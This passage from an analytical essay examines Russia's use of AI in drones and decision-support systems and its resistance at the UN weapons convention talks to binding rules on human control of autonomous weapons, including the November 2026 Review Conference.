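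These tools support decisions too, provided that a person really considers the recommendation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that in Russian doctrine, AI processes information and advises commanders, who keep formal authority. It also found that AI for analysing text, which higher-level decision support relies on, was developing slowly because systems were immature and certified software was in short supply.

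### Behind Ukraine, or ahead of it

In Meduza's *Forget 'The Terminator'* (2026), a November podcast interview, Nadibaidze judged that Russia still trailed Ukraine in military AI but that this did not make it less of a threat. She also argued that calling the Zaporizhzhia drone a "killer robot" misses what matters about the strike.

Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky, had given a different assessment in September. According to the Russian state broadcaster RT, he said Russia had overtaken Ukraine in using neural networks in drones. He named the V2U and the new Molniya as autonomous drones the Russian army already had. He added that Russian systems could recognise a soldier by his weapon, and that Ukraine was not yet using this technology on a large scale.

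RT had an interest in publicising a Ukrainian admission of weakness. The Ukrainian adviser may also have had reasons to stress a Russian lead, such as wanting more money for Ukraine's own drones. Still, his statement is specific and agrees with what CSIS reported about the V2U.

Beskrestnov and Nadibaidze may both be right, because he was speaking about drones and she about military AI in general, which includes decision-support systems such as Russia's Svod and Ukraine's Delta. Russia could be ahead in letting drones choose their targets but behind in most other military uses of AI. Any lead in drones may not last, since Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, says Ukraine is testing AI in Crimea that selects targets independently.

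Nadibaidze argued more broadly in 2022 that Russia did not need "cutting-edge AI technology" to be an influential actor. She based this partly on the growing number of English-language publications about Russian military AI. This was weak evidence, because analysts' attention to Russia does not show that its AI had changed anything on a battlefield.

The war has since provided better evidence. CSIS found that Russian developers adapt models that Western and Chinese companies have openly released, such as Llama and DeepSeek, rather than compete to build the most advanced general models. Dubow likewise says Russia lags in frontier models but leads in narrower military uses. According to an article in Russia.Post, computing power matters less for military AI. The Zaporizhzhia drone is a good example, since software that only has to recognise a few kinds of object can run on a computer that costs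 a few hundred dollars.

Nadibaidze was right that a country can be dangerous with AI that is well behind the best. It is harder to tell how much of the danger from Russian drones comes from AI, since a person still picks the target for most of the drones that have machine vision.

Russia's success also depends on other countries' technology. Russia can do without a leading AI industry as long as foreign companies continue to release their models and resellers continue to deliver chips. In *Artificial Intelligence, Technological Sovereignty, and Internet Control* (Ryzhova and Nadibaidze, 2026), an issue of the *Russian Analytical Digest*, Nadibaidze stresses the conflict between Russia's pursuit of technological independence and its reliance on foreign hardware. Kontur also found that dependence on imported semiconductors remained a problem for the industry.

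## Human control in Moscow's statements and in the Geneva talks

Russian officials have said for years that people must stay in control of weapons, although the drones Russia has sent to war reportedly include some that choose their own targets. Nadibaidze collects several of these statements from 2019 to 2021. The speakers agreed that human control mattered but meant different things by it.

Vitaly Davydov, the deputy head of the Advanced Research Foundation, suggested in April 2020 that armies needed combat robots so that people would not have to die in battle. He added that a human would always have to set the machines' tasks and control their actions. How much the human decides depends on the task. A soldier who orders a robot to destroy a particular tank has chosen the target himself, but if he orders it to guard a depot, the robot may have to identify intruders itself.

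In February 2019, Sergei Abramov, an industrial director at Rostec, said that many of the weapons the company was developing could select their own targets. He said that because this was a serious decision, anyone who switched a machine to full autonomy had to be "100% certain" that the target was right and belonged to the enemy. Abramov therefore asked for human judgement before the attack but not during it. This may be enough for a fixed target such as a bridge. It is less reassuring for a moving target such as a lorry, because a civilian vehicle may have taken its place by the time the weapon arrives.

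In 2019 the secretary of Russia's Security Council, Nikolai Patrushev, also called for regulation of military AI, and in 2021 its deputy chairman, the former president Dmitry Medvedev, urged restrictions on some uses of AI. Neither call led Russia's diplomats to support new international rules on weapons.

Putin said in December 2020 that AI could not be president of Russia because it had no "heart, no soul, no feelings of compassion and conscience". He added that it could assist a president and even be a good teacher. Nadibaidze suggests that these remarks may sum up the Russian approach. But Putin was talking about the presidency, and later that month he named robotic systems and drones among the technologies that could soon decide the outcome of a battle.

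Nadibaidze also connects Russian distrust of machines with the memory of Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 Petrov, a Soviet officer, received a satellite warning of a nuclear attack and correctly judged it a false alarm. He could do this because the system informed a person, as Svod does today, instead of launching a counterattack itself.

### What Russia told the UN

By 2022 Russia had opposed new rules on autonomous weapons throughout eight years of CCW discussions. It rejected a treaty, a political declaration and even a code of conduct. Its main argument was that international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight and whom they may attack, already applied to every weapon. Its delegates added that new rules were premature because fully autonomous weapons did not exist. They spoke of "potential LAWS" and in 2018 called the talks "speculative discussions divorced from reality".

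Russia's delegates nevertheless argued that future autonomous weapons would avoid some of the mistakes human operators make, as long as people first gave them adequate data. That condition is hard to meet in war because the enemy tries to disguise itself.

Russia claimed in a 2021 paper that the technology could reduce harm arising from an operator's errors, mental state, and "ethical, religious or moral values". Putin's diplomats thus counted moral values among the human weaknesses that machines could correct, which is odd given that he had treated conscience the year before as something valuable that machines lack.

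Russia said it did "not doubt the necessity of maintaining human control over the machine", but it wanted each state to choose how to exercise that control, and it said that operating a weapon directly was not the only way. In 2017 it allowed that "meaningful human control", a phrase many countries use for a common minimum standard, might be useful in the talks, but by 2019 it was calling such concepts purely subjective.

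Without a common standard, the principle requires very little of anyone. A government could decide that programming a drone before launch is sufficient control, even if nobody could contact the drone in flight.

Nadibaidze points out that Russia's delegates in Geneva claimed fully autonomous weapons did not exist, even though Shoigu announced at home in 2021 that Russia was producing them. The delegates also wanted to keep existing weapons with autonomous features out of the discussion, but cited the benefits of those weapons when they argued against restrictions.

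### Three machines under different definitions

Part of the contradiction comes from Russia's use of two definitions. The Defence Ministry's working definition of an autonomous weapons system covers unmanned equipment that is "not a munition" and performs military or support tasks, whether by remote control, autonomously, or through a mix of both. But at the UN, Russia wanted to discuss only "fully autonomous" systems.

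The table applies both definitions, and Heyns's definition, which Nadibaidze uses, to an Uran-9 that a soldier drives remotely, a Marker patrolling a spaceport, and a one-way attack drone that picks its own target.

| Machine | Defence Ministry | "Fully autonomous" | Heyns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven Uran-9 | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Patrolling Marker | Included | Included only if driving itself is enough | Excluded, unless it also selects and attacks targets |
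| One-way attack drone that picks its target | Excluded if it counts as a munition | Open to dispute, because a person launched it | Included |

The Defence Ministry's definition of autonomous weapons includes the Uran-9 even when a soldier makes every decision. It would also include ordinary remotely controlled drones, so Russia had many autonomous weapons in 2021. Russian diplomats could still say that fully autonomous weapons did not exist, because they were using a much narrower term.

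The words "not a munition" may be there to keep many guided missiles from counting as autonomous weapons. But a munition is something an army uses up in an attack, which also describes a one-way attack drone. The definition would then exclude a drone like the one that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, although it includes a robot tank with a soldier at the controls. An official could reply that such a drone is an aircraft carrying a munition, and the definition does not settle which reading is correct.

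The "fully autonomous" test has a different gap, in that a single human decision could exempt a weapon. A Russian diplomat could argue that the Zaporizhzhia drone was not fully autonomous because people had reportedly chosen the petrol station. By that standard almost no weapon would qualify, since somebody nearly always decides to launch it.

### A debate, or messages for different audiences?

Nadibaidze infers from the contradiction that Russia's politicians, diplomats and officers were still debating autonomy, but the contradiction alone does not support this. Shoigu wanted to show that the army was modern, and the diplomats wanted to prevent restrictions on it. A government in full agreement could have sent both messages, because each suited its audience.

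Nadibaidze's sources contain some disagreement among people addressing the same audience, which is better evidence. In February 2019 the Russian news agency Interfax reported that a Defence Ministry research institute had proposed letting combat robots attack. Three weeks later TASS published Abramov's warning about certainty. Some Russian scientists also openly favoured regulating AI on ethical grounds.

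Nadibaidze was probably right that Russian specialists disagreed, but there is much less reason to think their arguments affected policy. Russia continued to oppose new rules in Geneva, and when its view of meaningful human control changed, it moved further from a common standard.

### Great power identity or military interest

In a journal article later in 2022, Nadibaidze looked for the ideas behind Russia's position. She read the statements that Russian delegates submitted to CCW meetings from 2014 to March 2022 and listened to recordings of their speeches. She concluded that two beliefs guided that position: that the world is multipolar, with Russia as one of its centres of power, and that Russia should take part in world affairs as the equal of other great powers. The article extends her argument about status to diplomacy.

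The Russian delegates' frequent complaints about "politicisation" are Nadibaidze's best evidence. They objected to any definition that would divide weapons into good and bad ones according to some countries' preferences. In 2019 one of them warned that meaningful human control could become a tool for "narrowly focused national interests". Russia had similarly complained that the treaty banning cluster munitions defined those weapons to suit countries that wanted to keep a military advantage. The delegates also insisted on consensus, which gives Russia a veto much like the one it has in the UN Security Council.

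A simpler explanation, which Nadibaidze considers relevant but incomplete, is that Russia builds weapons with autonomous features and does not want them limited. She argues that if Russia thought it was behind its competitors, it should have welcomed rules that would hold them back.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because military interest can explain Russia's opposition to new rules even if Russia was losing the competition. Rules would have held back Russia's competitors only if those competitors had accepted and obeyed them, and the United States also opposed new ones. Cheating would be easy, because the same drone can carry software that waits for an operator's approval or software that does not. A country that is behind may also see autonomous weapons as its best chance of catching up, and Zysk found something close to this view in Russian thinking.

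The two accounts imply different Russian behavior in negotiations. A government that only wants freedom to build weapons would likely resist binding commitments, but it has little reason to care who else may speak. A government that wants recognition would likely also dispute procedure and the treatment of its delegates, even at meetings that don't affect its weapons.

### From human control to human responsibility

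The experts' group met in Geneva again from 31 August to 4 September 2026. According to a summary of a *Washington Post* report by the Russian news site Lenta.ru, Russia and the United States effectively blocked work on a binding agreement there and had several provisions on human control over AI decisions removed from the text. Russia had said for years that it accepted human control, but this shows that it was willing to put little of that in writing.

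Vadim Kozyulin, who in 2017 called combat robots a symbol of the army's renaissance, now works at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy. On 5 October he defended Russia's position to Lenta.ru, saying that individuals, commanders and the state remain responsible for obeying humanitarian law when they use AI. He argued that autonomy in some technical functions does not create an "irresponsible" weapon, because people and state bodies decide to develop, deploy and use it.

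Kozyulin is right that an army can't blame a drone for a war crime, but responsibility is different from control. A commander who launches a drone that nobody can contact may be fully responsible for what it does and still be unable to stop it when a child walks into view. Punishing him afterwards also requires a state willing to investigate its own soldiers. Countries that want rules on human control are trying to prevent such deaths, while Kozyulin's argument is mostly about who is responsible for them.

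### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's Review Conference, which opened on 16 November, was to make the next decision. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Ireland, had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. Most members supported a binding agreement, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, arguing that existing law was sufficient, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

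The dispute began the week before, at two annual meetings about mines, booby traps and explosives left behind by wars. Løvold (2026), in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, reports that both meetings ended without adopting an agenda because Russia wanted to restrict when observers could speak. Russia's main target was the European Union, which has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine.

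A Russian representative said that the EU had "continued to abuse its status as an observer" to "politicise the discussion". Russia would let observers speak only at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner", and it wanted the whole segment to stop if any country reported a breach. Ireland described this as "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and the United States also objected to the conditions.

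Russia then blocked the agenda on the first day of the Review Conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) reports that the other countries held informal talks instead, but that Russia kept the observers out. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

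*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final hours. It appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and much of it relies on delegates' accounts of closed meetings. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Over the week, these countries gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".

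At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft committed countries to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". The head of its delegation is said to have insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. This may have been true, or a way to refuse without arguing. Both phrases had been removed from the draft by half past three.

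The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and the group of experts will report back in 2028. The instrument could be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, and any member can block either. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half empty.

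Russia's refusal to negotiate is what we would expect from a state pursuing its military interests. Its identity as a great power may have contributed, but the United States, which sees its place in the world very differently, also worked to avoid binding rules. It had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command the month before. According to Stanciuc, EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted such rules.

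The dispute over observers fits the identity account better. Russia held up meetings on mines and old explosives for the same reason, though new rules on autonomous weapons were not at stake there. In March 2022, its delegation had also prevented the experts from discussing anything of substance, complaining that EU sanctions had put it in a "discriminatory position". Still, a government can want to quiet its critics without believing in its own greatness, and the days lost to procedure also left less time to agree on a treaty.

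In 2022, Nadibaidze advised campaigners to talk less about human dignity and more about global stability, for example by warning that malfunctions could escalate a crisis. She thought this would appeal more to the Russian government, which sees itself as a guarantor of world security. The advice remains largely untested, because the best-known appeals before the conference, including those from the Red Cross and Pope Leo XIV, were still mainly humanitarian.

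Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate it outside the CCW. Løvold reports that before the conference Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged countries to prepare a separate process like the one that produced the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Nadibaidze predicted in 2022 that Russia would be unlikely to join such a process because it would have no veto there. Russia's military interest in autonomous weapons also suggests that it would stay out. A treaty would not bind Russia if it did not join, but Nadibaidze argued that such a treaty could still make these weapons harder to produce, sell and use by changing what other countries regard as acceptable.
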